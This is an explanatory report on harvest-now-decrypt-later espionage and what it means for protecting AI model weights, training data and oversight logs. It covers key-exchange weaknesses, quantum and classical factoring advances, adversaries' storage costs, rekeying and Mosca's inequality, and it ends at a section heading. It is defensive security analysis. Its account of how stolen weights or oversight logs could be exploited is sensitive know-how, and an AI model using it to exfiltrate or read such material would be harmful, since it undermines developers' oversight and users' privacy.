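# Harvest now, decrypt later as a precedent for protecting stored AI model weights, training data and oversight logs

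## Harvest now, decrypt later, and what AI developers store

Harvest now, decrypt later is a method of espionage in which an adversary records encrypted data that it cannot yet read and keeps it until someone finds a way to break the encryption. Governments and standards bodies discuss the method mainly in connection with quantum computers, which could one day break much of the encryption on the internet. The threat is a common argument for replacing encryption years before anyone can break it, because new encryption does not protect data that an adversary has already recorded.

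AI developers store model weights, training data, and the records that staff use to supervise the models in operation. An adversary might also copy this material and keep it. Whether the argument for early protection applies here depends on how encryption works and on the form in which a thief obtains the material.

### One recorded connection

Suppose that in 2022 a hospital sends a patient's genetic test result to a specialist in another city. The computers use TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, and an intelligence service has tapped a fibre-optic cable along the route. The service records the whole exchange, from the opening messages, in which the computers agree on a secret key, to the test result, encrypted with that key. Neither the hospital nor the specialist notices. According to *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares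 Mendoza and colleagues, 2026), passive taps set off no alert and leave no forensic trace.

The service then has to keep the recording, perhaps for decades. Storage costs very little for a state that already has access to the cable.

The adversary can unlock the recording when an enabling advance arrives, meaning any later development that makes a stored copy more useful than on the day the adversary took it. Here the advance would be a machine or a mathematical method that recovers the secret key from the opening messages. Blanco-Romero and colleagues simulated this step. No existing quantum computer can do the hard calculation, so they altered the encryption software to save the secret numbers that a future machine would recover. A separate program, given only those numbers and the recorded packets, rebuilt the keys and decrypted the traffic in all four protocols they tried: TLS 1.2, TLS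 1.3, QUIC (a newer transport protocol for the web) and SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines and move files. The experiment shows that the rest of the unlocking is routine, though not when a suitable quantum computer will exist.

Finally, the service uses the information it has decrypted. The shelf life of information is how long its exposure would still do harm. A genetic result from 2022 has a long shelf life because it still describes the patient in 2040, and to some extent the patient's children. A login code from the same day expired within minutes, so decrypting it later is wasted effort.

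The hospital can influence only the first of these steps. If it installs better encryption in 2027, that will protect new messages but not the 2022 recording. Andrew Regenscheid, a mathematician at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says in NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk* that waiting until the quantum computer exists is too late for information that must stay secret for years. A rule known as Mosca's inequality uses this reasoning to set a deadline. NSA (2026), the American signals-intelligence agency, states as a fact that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, though its announcement gives no cases.

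### Why the key exchange is the weak point

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble a message. The most common symmetric cipher is AES. Its strongest form, AES-256, uses a 256-bit key, so an attacker who tries keys one by one faces 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. AES is fast, and it does most of the encryption on both internet connections and disks. But the hospital and the specialist need the same key, and they cannot safely send it unencrypted over a line that someone may be tapping.

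Public-key encryption avoids this problem by using a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the owner's public key, but only the private key, which the owner keeps secret, can decrypt it. RSA, a long-established method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Most connections now use a related technique for the key exchange, when two computers agree on the secret key for a connection. Each computer picks a secret number and sends only a disguised version of it.

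A example with small numbers shows how this works. Everyone, including the eavesdropper, knows the numbers 5 and 23. The hospital picks the secret number 3, computes 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The specialist picks 8 and sends the remainder of 5⁸, which is 16. The hospital then raises 16 to the power 3, the specialist raises 10 to the power 8, and after dividing by 23 both get the remainder 2, the shared secret from which they derive an AES key. The eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 10 and 16, but needs one of the secret exponents to get 2. Finding such an exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem, and for numbers hundreds of digits long, no published method lets an ordinary computer solve it in a practical time. Current systems mostly run the same procedure on elliptic curves, where points on a curve replace the powers and much shorter numbers, typically 256 bits,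 are enough.

Shor's algorithm, a procedure for quantum computers, solves both the factoring problem and the discrete logarithm problem. Because the remainders repeat in a regular cycle (the powers of 5 in the example start again after 22 steps), the algorithm can turn the search for the secret exponent into a search for a repeating pattern, which a quantum computer can detect efficiently. The work grows only as a modest power of the key's length, so longer keys add little protection. A cryptographically relevant quantum computer is one that can break the public-key encryption in common use this way. Regenscheid notes that today's machines are much too small and unstable to do so.

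Nobody has found a comparable pattern in AES. The best general quantum attack on it, Grover's algorithm, only speeds up guessing, by searching *N* keys in roughly √*N* steps. That reduces AES-256 from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still some 3 × 10³⁸. Blanco-Romero and colleagues therefore treat symmetric ciphers as secure at doubled key sizes and assume the adversary will attack the key exchange. *Harvest Now, Decrypt Later* (Beveridge and Butcher, 2023), a blog post from the security vendor Entrust, reports NIST's position that AES-192 and AES-256 should hold for the next couple of decades.

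How much recorded traffic an adversary can read after breaking one key depends on the protocol. In an older mode of TLS 1.2, the sender encrypts the key material under the server's long-term RSA key, so anyone who steals or calculates that key can read every recorded session that relied on it. Newer protocols create fresh secrets for each connection and then discard them. This provides forward secrecy, which means that stealing a server's long-term key does not expose its past connections. Against a quantum computer, forward secrecy only adds work, since the adversary must solve a separate problem for each connection it wants to read. A connection that carries several terabytes may take no more work to break than one that carries a page of test results. TLS 1.3 can refresh its keys during a long transfer, but it derives each new key from the previous one, so solving one exchange exposes everything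 that follows. SSH can run a completely new exchange at each refresh, which forces the adversary to break each exchange separately.

The advance that makes later decryption possible need not be a quantum computer. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that no official has named the affected algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from NSA's recommendations that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Those curves are commonly used for key exchange, so if he is right, an adversary might one day open the hospital's recording with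 ordinary computers. However, Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that NSA did not describe the algorithms on its removal list as broken, and that the agencies involved see no immediate and widespread threat.

Future traffic can be protected with post-quantum cryptography, which consists of public-key methods designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST finished its first three post-quantum standards in 2024. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reports that ML-KEM, the standard for key exchange, already works in most web servers and browsers and in SSH, and that the messaging services Signal and iMessage also use it. Many services deploy it in a hybrid key exchange, which combines an older method with a post-quantum one so that an attacker must break both. By late 2025, more than half of the human-initiated traffic on the network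 of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, had post-quantum protection.

A different Anthropic result, published on 30 November 2026, concerned lattices, the mathematics on which ML-KEM relies, and caused some alarm. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, concluded that, against the NIST standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far out of practical reach. NIST (2026) also remains confident in its standards. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, so some of what they send today is presumably still protected by older methods.

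### What AI developers store

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, which adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well. The weights and the architecture, the plan by which the numbers combine, are together sufficient to run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the weights of leading models in the terabytes. For example, a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a pocket-sized drive. Checkpoints, the snapshots that developers save during training, can be several times larger because they also contain the working numbers of the training procedure. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and RAND observes that there is no value in securing particular copies once weights are public.

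Training data is the text, code, images and other material from which a model learns. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, learned from more than 10 terabytes. That would be a little over two trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, at about four and a half bytes of English per token. The figure is old, and collections that include video are far larger. Much training data comes from public web pages or commercial aggregators, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Other parts may be private, such as licensed archives or users' conversations.

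Oversight logs are the stored prompts, outputs, model reasoning, monitor verdicts and incident records that people use to supervise AI systems. A monitor is a program, often an AI model, that reads what a system is doing and flags anything suspicious. Unlike finished weights, which stay the same size, the logs keep growing for as long as people use the model, unless the developer deletes some. An exchange of 2,000 tokens takes up roughly 9 kilobytes, so a hypothetical service that handles 100 million such exchanges a day and keeps them all adds about 0.9 terabytes of text daily, or some 330 terabytes a year.

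None of this material sits in one place. In 2024 RAND urged developers to centralise all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems, and listed this among the measures that leading companies had not yet fully carried out. Arrangements differ from company to company, but a typical distribution looks like this:

| Place | Model weights | Training data | Oversight logs |
|---|---|---|---|
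| Training clusters | Current weights and recent checkpoints | The cleaned collection, in constant use | Outputs and test results from training runs |
| Inference servers, which run the model for users | Complete copies, one for each group of machines | Usually none | New prompts and outputs, on their way to storage |
| Backups | Older checkpoints and released versions | Raw and cleaned versions | Past logs, for as long as retention rules allow |
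| Cloud partners | Copies on rented machines, or for the partner's own customers | Often the main store | Records of use through the partner's service |
| Outside evaluators, who test models | Seldom; most evaluators work through an interface | Seldom, and then samples | Transcripts of their own tests |

### Encrypted copies and readable copies

A thief may leave these places with either an encrypted copy, which the thief has no key to open, or a readable copy, which can be used at once. Suppose a developer moves a model from a training cluster to a cloud partner. A spy who taps the line between them gets an encrypted copy, but one who downloads the same file using an administrator's stolen password gets a readable copy. This can happen even if the disk encryption is excellent, because the storage system decrypts files for any user who appears to have permission. A machine that runs the model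 must also ordinarily hold the decrypted weights in its memory.

Someone who holds an encrypted copy must wait for a way to break it, and the chances depend on what was copied. Recorded traffic includes the opening messages of the key exchange, which are its weak point. A stolen backup drive encrypted with AES-256 may contain no key exchange at all. If the developer keeps the key elsewhere, Shor's algorithm does not help, and the thief must obtain the key or hope for an advance against AES itself. Some storage systems, however, keep the AES key on the same drive and protect it with a public-key method such as RSA. A thief who has that drive can attack the protected key much as the intelligence service attacks the hospital's opening messages. An inventory that lists backups only as "encrypted" therefore doesn't show whether the key is on the drive or how it is protected.

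A thief who steals a readable copy can use it without waiting. For stolen weights, RAND lists only two other things the thief needs: computing power to run the model, which it estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Stolen logs and text collections are even easier to use, since any computer can search them.

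The holder of a readable copy waits only if an enabling advance will make it worth more. Cheaper chips might let a small group run a model that once required a data centre, and a better search tool might find the few damaging conversations in 300 terabytes of logs. Researchers might also get better at exploiting memorisation, a model's retention of passages from its training data, and recover private text from weights stolen years before. Stockpiling means keeping a copy mainly for uses that are not yet possible, whether or not the copy is encrypted. Waiting has a drawback for the holder of a working model, which may fall behind newer ones. The hospital's eavesdropper loses nothing by waiting, because it cannot yet read the file it holds.

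The case for protecting internet traffic early requires four conditions to hold together: an adversary can copy the traffic unnoticed, the adversary cannot exploit it yet, the contents will still matter when the encryption is broken, and only protection applied before the theft helps. The argument applies to AI assets only where the asset and the kind of copy resemble recorded traffic closely enough in these respects.

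## How encrypted traffic is collected and kept, and what it costs

Anyone deciding how urgently to replace encryption has to judge whether adversaries record traffic they cannot read, and how much it costs them to keep it. Public evidence on whether they record it is patchy. The best of it is old, and most of it concerns the United States rather than its adversaries.

### Venona

On 1 February 1943 the US Army's Signal Intelligence Service, a forerunner of the NSA, began a small secret programme to study encrypted Soviet diplomatic cables. According to Benson's *The Venona Story*, the service had already accumulated the messages. It did not yet know whether it could read them.

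Soviet clerks used a codebook to turn each message into groups of digits, then added digits from a one-time pad, a page of random numbers that sender and receiver should use once and destroy. If clerks follow that rule, nobody can break the method, even with unlimited computing power. But the Soviet service that produced the pads had issued some pages twice. Suppose two clerks add the same key, 6594, to different code groups, digit by digit without carrying. One clerk's 2718 becomes 8202, and the other's 4031 becomes 0525. An analyst who subtracts the second result from the first, digit by digit without borrowing, gets 8787, which is also the difference between 2718 and 4031 because the key cancels out. The analyst can then guess a common word at that point in one message and check whether the guess makes sense of the other.

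Analysts had decrypted a first message by 1946, and the programme, later code-named Venona, ran until October 1980. By then they had read portions of nearly 3,000 cables sent from 1939 to 1948, according to RealClearHistory's *Venona's Revelation of Soviet Spy Ring* (2019). The decrypts revealed Soviet agents in the Manhattan Project and in Britain, Canada and Australia. *VENONA An Overview*, a history of the programme, describes those 3,000 as a small part of the many thousands of messages Soviet offices sent. Some code names appeared only once or twice, and nobody has identified the people behind them.

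Venona shows that a state will keep unreadable messages for decades, and that their contents can still matter when it reads them. It is a poor guide to how much of a modern archive a state could decrypt, because the Venona analysts depended on a mistake by the senders that affected only some messages. A cryptographically relevant quantum computer would work on any recorded exchange that used the older public-key methods.

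### Rules for keeping what NSA cannot read

More recent evidence comes from the NSA's own rules. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the agency to collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Americans' messages are inevitably collected too, so the agency must follow written procedures on what to keep and destroy. The 2009 version was leaked to the Guardian, and Techdirt's *NSA* (June 2013) drew attention to a clause that treated encrypted messages differently. The US government declassified the October 2011 version in August 2013. Wittes and Mirski (2013), in *The NSA Documents, Part VI*, found it largely the same as the leaked one.

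The 2011 version of *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* required staff to destroy a purely domestic communication promptly once they recognised it as such, unless the director decided in writing that an exception applied. One exception covered information useful for code-breaking. Under it, the agency could keep an encrypted message for as long as it was "subject to, or of use in, cryptanalysis", but could normally keep an unencrypted message for only five years after the legal authorisation for the collection expired.

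NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) no longer has a code-breaking exception in its section on domestic communications, but it keeps the exception for foreign communications that involve or mention Americans. NSA may keep these communications for as long as the encrypted information is useful for code-breaking, and the five-year limit, where it applies, starts on the day of decryption. An encrypted message that NSA records in 2026 and decrypts in 2040 could therefore stay in its files until 2045. Other laws and policies govern how long NSA may keep communications that involve only foreigners.

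This is good evidence of intent, since the agency wrote a longer retention period specifically for material it cannot yet read. But the rules only permit retention, and they contain no figures for how much encrypted material NSA holds and no mention of quantum computers. The same clause would cover an analyst who keeps a message for a few months in the hope of getting its key from a seized laptop. The rules are also not direct evidence of what China or Russia does, although it would be surprising if their agencies worked under stricter limits.

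### Evidence about adversaries today

On 2 December 2026, NSA stated that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information. In earlier joint guidance with NIST and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, it had said that they *may be* doing so. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), who cite that guidance in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, attribute the caution to the secrecy of intelligence work. That may be right, but secrecy could explain almost any wording.

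The new sentence deserves some weight because NSA is better placed than almost anyone to know what foreign services collect. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) says the agency does not make such statements lightly, but he means the whole announcement and adds no evidence of harvesting. The announcement is also an appeal to system owners to spend money on new encryption, and it gives no cases that an outsider could check.

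Diversions of traffic through unintended networks are better documented. Internet networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and other networks generally accept these announcements. In April 2020 the Russian operator Rostelecom announced routes for more than 8,000 blocks of addresses belonging to Google, Amazon, Facebook, Cloudflare and others, which drew their traffic through Russian infrastructure for about an hour. In June 2019 a leak from a Swiss data centre sent traffic for several large European mobile networks through China Telecom for more than two hours. Mothukuri and Parizi call these incidents consistent with harvesting, but they concede that configuration errors can cause them, and they cite no evidence that either operator recorded anything. A diversion is also a strange way to harvest in secret, because network engineers around the world can see the false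 routes, while a passive tap on a cable is much harder to notice.

In *Is Harvest Now, Decrypt Later (HNDL) Real?*, Ivezic (2026) says the title question is the one he hears most often when he briefs company boards. A sceptic can fairly point out that nobody outside government has published a recent case in which a named adversary recorded encrypted traffic, kept it to decrypt later and then read it. The usual answer is that passive taps leave no trace. That explains the lack of proof but is not evidence of collection, since there would be no trace whether or not a tap existed.

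NSA published the first Venona translations in July 1995, roughly fifty years after the Soviet messages were sent. If a foreign service is running a similar programme in 2026 and keeps it secret for as long, the public might learn of it in the 2070s. So the public record supports a fairly strong belief that capable states keep some encrypted traffic for later, but almost no conclusion about how much. Storage costs help to limit estimates of the amount.

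### Testing the attack from recording to decryption

Blanco-Romero and colleagues give the most detailed public estimate, and their simulated attack also shows how careful an adversary must be with a recording. The researchers decrypted the traffic, and the keys they calculated matched, byte for byte, those the software had used.

An adversary who records TLS or SSH traffic has to keep the opening messages of each session intact, including bytes that appear useless. Both protocols calculate their keys partly from a hash of those messages, so removing any bytes leads to the wrong keys. The software still produces a key without any warning, and the adversary discovers the mistake only when the decryption yields nonsense.

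The test ran on one computer sending data to itself, so no packets were lost. Recording is harder on the real internet, because traffic often takes different routes in each direction and an adversary needs both halves of the key exchange. In the earlier example with small numbers, an adversary who records only the hospital's message gets 10 but not 16. A quantum computer could work out from the 10 that the hospital's secret was 3, but the adversary still could not calculate the shared secret, 2, without the specialist's 16. An unknown share of real recordings must be useless for such reasons.

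### What storage costs

To estimate the size of an archive, Blanco-Romero and colleagues begin with a single connection. Once the adversary has stripped away the network's delivery labels, the stored size is

*S*(*P*) = *H* + *C* + *P* + *n*ω

Here *P* is the size of the content, *H* is the size of the opening messages, *C* covers extra setup that only SSH needs, *n* is the number of encrypted records the protocol splits the content into, and ω is the overhead on each record. In TLS 1.3 the opening messages take about 2,160 bytes, and each record holds up to 16,384 bytes of content and adds 22 bytes of overhead. A 2-megabyte web page therefore needs 123 records and takes up 2,004,866 bytes, only 0.24% more than the page. A 1-kilobyte message takes up about 3.2 kilobytes, but small messages contribute so little to total traffic that the researchers can treat the archive as the same size as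 the traffic.

The adversary can't shrink the stored data much either, because well-encrypted data looks random, which leaves no patterns to compress and no duplicates to find. If a million households stream the same film, an adversary who records every stream has to store a million different files.

The researchers assume global internet traffic in 2025 is 8.8 zettabytes, or 8.8 billion terabytes, and price storage at $12.16 per terabyte per year, a commercial cloud rate that includes staff, power and buildings. They regard this rate as an upper limit because a state could use magnetic tape. Tape costs a one-time $5.25 per terabyte at volume prices and lasts more than 50 years with almost no electricity. The last column below shows the cost of storing their volumes at that tape price.

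| Share of global traffic | Volume in one year (million terabytes) | Cloud storage, per year | Blank tape, paid once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | $1.1 billion | $0.46 billion |
| 10% | 880 | $11 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 100% | 8,800 | $107 billion | $46 billion |

The tape figures cover one copy and exclude drives, buildings and staff. A 2-terabyte recording of an AI model in transit would be much smaller, and keeping it in the cloud would cost only about $24 a year.

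The cloud column gives the cost of holding one year's harvest for one year. A real programme would have to keep the old recordings while adding new ones, so Blanco-Romero and colleagues calculate the total as

Total cost = Σ (*T* − *i*) × *V*₀(1 + γ)ⁱ × *C*₀(1 − δ)ⁱ, added up for *i* = 0, 1, …, *T* − 1

- *T* is the number of years until the adversary can decrypt the archive, and *i* counts the years from the start of collection.
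- *T* − *i* is how long the adversary must store the recordings from year *i*. With *T* = 10, the first year's recordings need ten years of storage and the last year's need one.
- *V*₀ is the volume collected in the first year, and γ is the yearly growth in traffic, so *V*₀(1 + γ)ⁱ is the volume collected in year *i*.
- *C*₀ is the starting price of storing a terabyte for a year, and δ is the yearly fall in that price. If prices rise, δ is negative.

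The researchers assume that traffic grows by 20–30% a year and that the yearly change in storage prices is between a 10% rise and a 20% fall. At the middle of both ranges (25% growth, with prices falling 5%), collecting 1% of global traffic for ten years costs about $108 billion. With no growth and steady prices, it would cost about $59 billion. Both results fall within the researchers' range of tens to hundreds of billions. The formula slightly overstates the cost when prices fall, because it charges for each year's recordings at the price in the year of collection for as long as the adversary keeps them. On tape at a constant $5.25, the harvest with 25% growth would require about $15 billion of blank media over the ten years.

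These sums are large even for a major power, so the researchers' description of storage as "economically trivial" seems too strong for anything near 10% of the world's traffic. The full $107 billion a year may fit within a leading state's defence budget, as they argue, but the state would also need enough storage equipment. They cite China's 2025 target for total national data storage, 1.8 zettabytes, which would hold only about a fifth of the data from one year of full capture. The calculation is much more convincing for an adversary that collects only from chosen targets.

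### The cost of getting the traffic

The model by Blanco-Romero and colleagues starts once the adversary has the data. They deliberately leave out the cost of interception, which varies too much between countries to fit in one formula. An adversary might tap a cable, persuade an internet provider to cooperate or place equipment in a data centre. Some governments can also make others pay. Russia's Yarovaya law, for example, makes internet providers responsible for storing traffic.

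The recorded traffic also has to be carried from the taps to the archive. One per cent of global traffic is 241 million gigabytes a day, which would require a continuous rate of about 22 terabits per second. A government could do this openly on its own territory, but would struggle to hide it in someone else's. Given storage prices and the difficulty of moving this much data, it is easy to believe that selected connections are recorded, but implausible that all traffic is.

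Eavesdroppers can currently select traffic by website without difficulty, because an ordinary TLS 1.3 connection sends the website's name unencrypted in its opening messages. They can, for example, keep traffic to a hospital and discard streamed films. A newer feature, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name, but this helps only if many websites share the same internet address, as they do behind large content delivery networks. Eavesdroppers must then guess the destination from the timing and size of packets, and will keep some useless recordings and miss some useful ones.

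The move to post-quantum cryptography makes it easier in one respect to choose which traffic to store. The two computers in a connection announce their choice of key exchange unencrypted, so the adversary can discard the connections it doesn't expect to break and store only the rest. An organisation that migrates late would be in a shrinking set of targets, whose traffic would therefore cost less to store. Blanco-Romero and colleagues note that no existing model includes this effect.

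### How much one broken key opens

After storing the traffic, the adversary must pay to decrypt it, and the choice of protocol affects this cost far more than the cost of storage. The table shows what an adversary gains by recovering one secret.

| Protocol and mode | Secret the adversary recovers | Traffic it opens |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.2 with a long-term RSA key | The server's private key | Every recorded session that used that key |
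| TLS 1.2 with fresh key exchange, TLS 1.3 or QUIC | One temporary secret | One session |
| TLS 1.3 with early data | The temporary secret of an earlier session | That session, and the early data in later sessions that depend on it |
| SSH | One temporary secret | The traffic up to the next key exchange |

Decrypting a million recorded visits to one server can take up to a million calculations under TLS 1.3 instead of one, so an adversary has to decide which visits are worth the machine time.

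When a browser returns to a website, it can use a ticket from its previous visit to encrypt some data, called early data, before any new key exchange. Anyone who breaks the earlier session can calculate the key for that data as well. Some websites also resume whole sessions without a new exchange, which exposes those sessions in the same way. Administrators can turn off early data, which adds one round trip, and require a new exchange for every resumed session. Shorter ticket lifetimes, such as five minutes instead of a day, also limit how much later traffic one broken session exposes.

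### Making decryption more expensive

SSH can repeat the entire key exchange in the middle of a transfer, a process called rekeying. An administrator sets a limit on how much data may pass before the next exchange. If the transfer contains *P* bytes and each exchange protects *R* bytes, the adversary must recover *P*/*R* secrets, rounded up, to decrypt it all.

For a 5-megabyte file and a limit of 64 kilobytes, this rule predicts 79 secrets, but Blanco-Romero and colleagues measured only 37. OpenSSH, the SSH program they tested, counts the encrypted packets, including their padding, rather than the contents of the file, so the 64-kilobyte limit let about 127 kilobytes of the file through before each new exchange. The recording grew by only 2.1%, or about 105 kilobytes, a little under 3 kilobytes per exchange. If a future quantum computer needs an hour per secret, the adversary would need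 37 hours for this file instead of one. It could divide the work among several machines, since each exchange is a separate problem.

The benefit grows with the size of the transfer. A 2-terabyte file at the same setting would involve about 16 million exchanges, and one machine taking an hour to recover each secret would need about 1,800 years. That setting would be impractical, though, because pausing the transfer for a twentieth of a second at each exchange would add nine days. A new exchange after every gigabyte would add less than two minutes and still leave the adversary with 2,000 secrets to recover, which would take one machine 83 days.

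TLS 1.3 and QUIC, which carry most internet traffic, have no equivalent in general use. Engineers have drafted an extension that would add one, but Blanco-Romero and colleagues found in March 2026 that deployment had not begun. Until the extension is deployed, a sender can get the same effect by splitting a large transfer across many connections, provided that each performs its own key exchange. In 15 test transfers that opened new connections at regular intervals, the number of secrets matched the formula exactly.

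Rekeying does little to protect a secret at the beginning of a transfer. If the adversary wants only a password in the first 4 kilobytes, it needs one key, however often the keys change afterwards. Administrators can also make each key harder to calculate by choosing a larger elliptic curve, or make the recordings bigger by adding padding. Padding is poor value, because the sender pays more to transmit each extra byte than a state with a tape library pays to store it.

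All these measures only multiply the work of breaking one key exchange, so their value depends on how hard one exchange is to break. If each takes an hour on a rare and expensive machine, an adversary facing 37 times the work may look elsewhere. But if a mathematical discovery lets an ordinary computer break one in ten seconds, decrypting the whole 5-megabyte file takes about six minutes. Blanco-Romero and colleagues therefore recommend rekeying only as an additional layer and regard post-quantum key exchange as the real remedy.

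## When stored traffic becomes readable, and who bears the loss

A stored recording harms someone only if its contents still matter when an adversary can decrypt it. Organisations can use Mosca's inequality, which is based on this condition and named after the Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca, to check whether starting to replace their encryption today is already too late. The answer depends on when adversaries will be able to decrypt the recordings. Nobody knows that date, and it became harder to estimate in the first days of December 2026.

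### Mosca's inequality

Suppose a hospital starts to replace its encryption today and needs *y* years to finish. Until then, it keeps sending records under the old encryption, which an adversary will be able to break *z* years from today. Each record must stay secret for *x* years after the hospital sends it.

A record that leaves the hospital in year *t* stays sensitive until year *t* + *x*. The adversary can read it from year *z*, so it is exposed for

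*t* + *x* − *z* years

If the result is zero or less, the record has lapsed in time. The later a record leaves, the later it lapses, so the worst case is the last record under the old encryption, which leaves in year *y*. The hospital is too late for at least some of its records if

*x* + *y* > *z*

The table shows how long an adversary could make harmful use of medical records with a shelf life of 25 years, and of financial records with a shelf life of seven, if migration takes three years and the encryption is broken eight years from now.

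| | Sent today | Sent in year 1 | Sent in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records (*x* = 25) | 17 years | 18 years | 20 years |
| Financial records (*x* = 7) | Lapsed a year earlier | Lapsed just in time | 2 years |

A bank that finished migrating in one year instead of three would avoid the loss altogether. A faster migration would reduce the number of records the hospital exposes, but whatever it sends before the change would still be readable for 17 years or more.

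*A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (Bouke, 2026) does the same sum for a single item, subtracting its shelf life from the date of the break to get its deadline. If the break comes at the end of 2034, financial records need new encryption by the end of 2027, and medical records needed it by the end of 2009. Even if its shelf life is only 25 years, the genetic result that the hospital sent in 2022 missed its deadline by about 13 years.

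The forecast also matters more to a bank than to a hospital. The financial records are safe if the break takes ten years or longer, so the bank's plans depend heavily on *z*. The medical records are safe only if it takes at least 28 years, so the hospital can be quite wrong about *z* without changing its plans.

The inequality is crude because it treats the break as a single day on which every recording becomes readable. Each key would take machine time to break, and the owner of the first suitable machine would start with the most valuable targets. A record that could be exposed according to the inequality may therefore never be decrypted.

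### Forecasts of a quantum computer

One way to estimate *z* is to ask specialists. Mosca and the physicist Marco Piani regularly survey researchers for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, on how likely it is that a quantum computer will be able to break 2,048-bit RSA within a day. The average answer for the next ten years was between 19% and 34% in their 2024 report, and between 28% and 49% in the 2025 report. The averages are ranges because respondents choose a band of probabilities instead of a single figure. Since *x* + *y* is also ten for the financial records, this is roughly the chance that the last of them, if an adversary recorded it, will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

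The respondents are a few dozen people, most of whom work on quantum computers, and they may be too optimistic about their own field. Other forecasts are no more precise. Segal (2026), in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, writes that government and industry are working on the assumption of five to ten years. Google suggested in March 2026 that the date could be as early as 2029 (Muncaster, 2026, *Europol and US GAO Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats*). Bouke reports estimates from about a decade to considerably longer.

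Another way is to work out how large a machine the attack needs and compare it with the machines that exist. Size is measured in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Physical qubits make errors so often that engineers must combine many into one reliable qubit, so estimates of the number needed are large. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, cut the estimate to under a million physical qubits, mainly through more efficient arithmetic and denser storage of idle qubits.

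Gidney's smaller machine would need up to a week for each key. Running one million qubits for a week takes 168 million qubit-hours, about the same as the 160 million needed to run twenty million qubits for eight hours. His result therefore brings the first break closer without much reducing the machine time per key. At a week per key, one machine could break 52 keys a year, which is plenty for an adversary who wants one server's long-term RSA key but very few for one who wants to read a million separate sessions.

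Two papers from early 2026 lowered the requirement again. Researchers at the start-up Iceberg Quantum described the Pinnacle Architecture, a design that would break 2,048-bit RSA with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, although it needs connections between distant qubits that are harder to build. A Google team estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would break a 256-bit elliptic curve within minutes. The Google estimate matters more for recorded web traffic, most of which used such curves for key exchange. At ten minutes per key, one machine would open more than 50,000 sessions a year.

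These calculations describe machines that nobody has built, and they assume that only about one operation in a thousand goes wrong, across the whole machine and for as long as the attack runs. Still, the requirement for RSA fell by a factor of about 200 in seven years without any new hardware, so an organisation that sets *z* by watching only hardware will probably set it too high.

Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, doubts that quantum computers will ever be able to break real encryption keys. In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus, and a Dog* (2025), he and Stephan Neuhaus reproduced the published records for factoring by quantum computer, using the equipment named in the title. This was possible because the original experimenters had picked numbers with unusually convenient factors, or had used the known answer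 to simplify the calculation. This evidence suggests that quantum computers have made almost no progress toward breaking real keys in over twenty years.

Gutmann and Neuhaus are right about the factoring records, but those records are a poor gauge of progress. A quantum computer needs working error correction before it can factor even a modest number without such shortcuts. Once it has that, factoring larger numbers mostly requires more of the same parts. The absence of shortcut-free factoring today makes a break in the next year or two unlikely, but it is weak evidence about 2036. Even if the machine doesn't arrive until 2050, the hospital's last patient record would still be exposed for four years, so only someone who expects no break before the mid-2050s can ignore the medical case.

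### Old recordings under 1,024-bit keys

For some stored traffic, *z* has already shrunk to almost nothing, even without quantum computers. On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number from a public challenge, with the help of the company's AI model Claude. The record had been 829 bits from 2020 until 16 days earlier, when Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026), the AI agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines, without needing new mathematics.

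Weis said that many organisations with data-centre fleets of such processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. The usual formula for the best published factoring method supports this claim, since it gives a 1,024-bit number roughly 30 times the work of an 896-bit one. A 2,048-bit number would take tens of billions of times the work of the 896-bit one, so the result does not endanger the RSA keys in common use today.

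Websites had largely abandoned 1,024-bit keys by 2014, so the recordings at risk are mostly from before then. Many sites at that time used an older TLS mode in which one long-term RSA key opens every session. If an adversary recorded such a hospital site's traffic in 2010 and factors its key in late 2026, it can read all of that traffic. A medical record that stays sensitive for 25 years could still cause harm for about nine more years, while a financial record from the same day would have stopped being sensitive in 2017.

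### The announcements of 30 November to 5 December 2026

The announcements of that week concerned two separate discoveries, which many readers merged into one.

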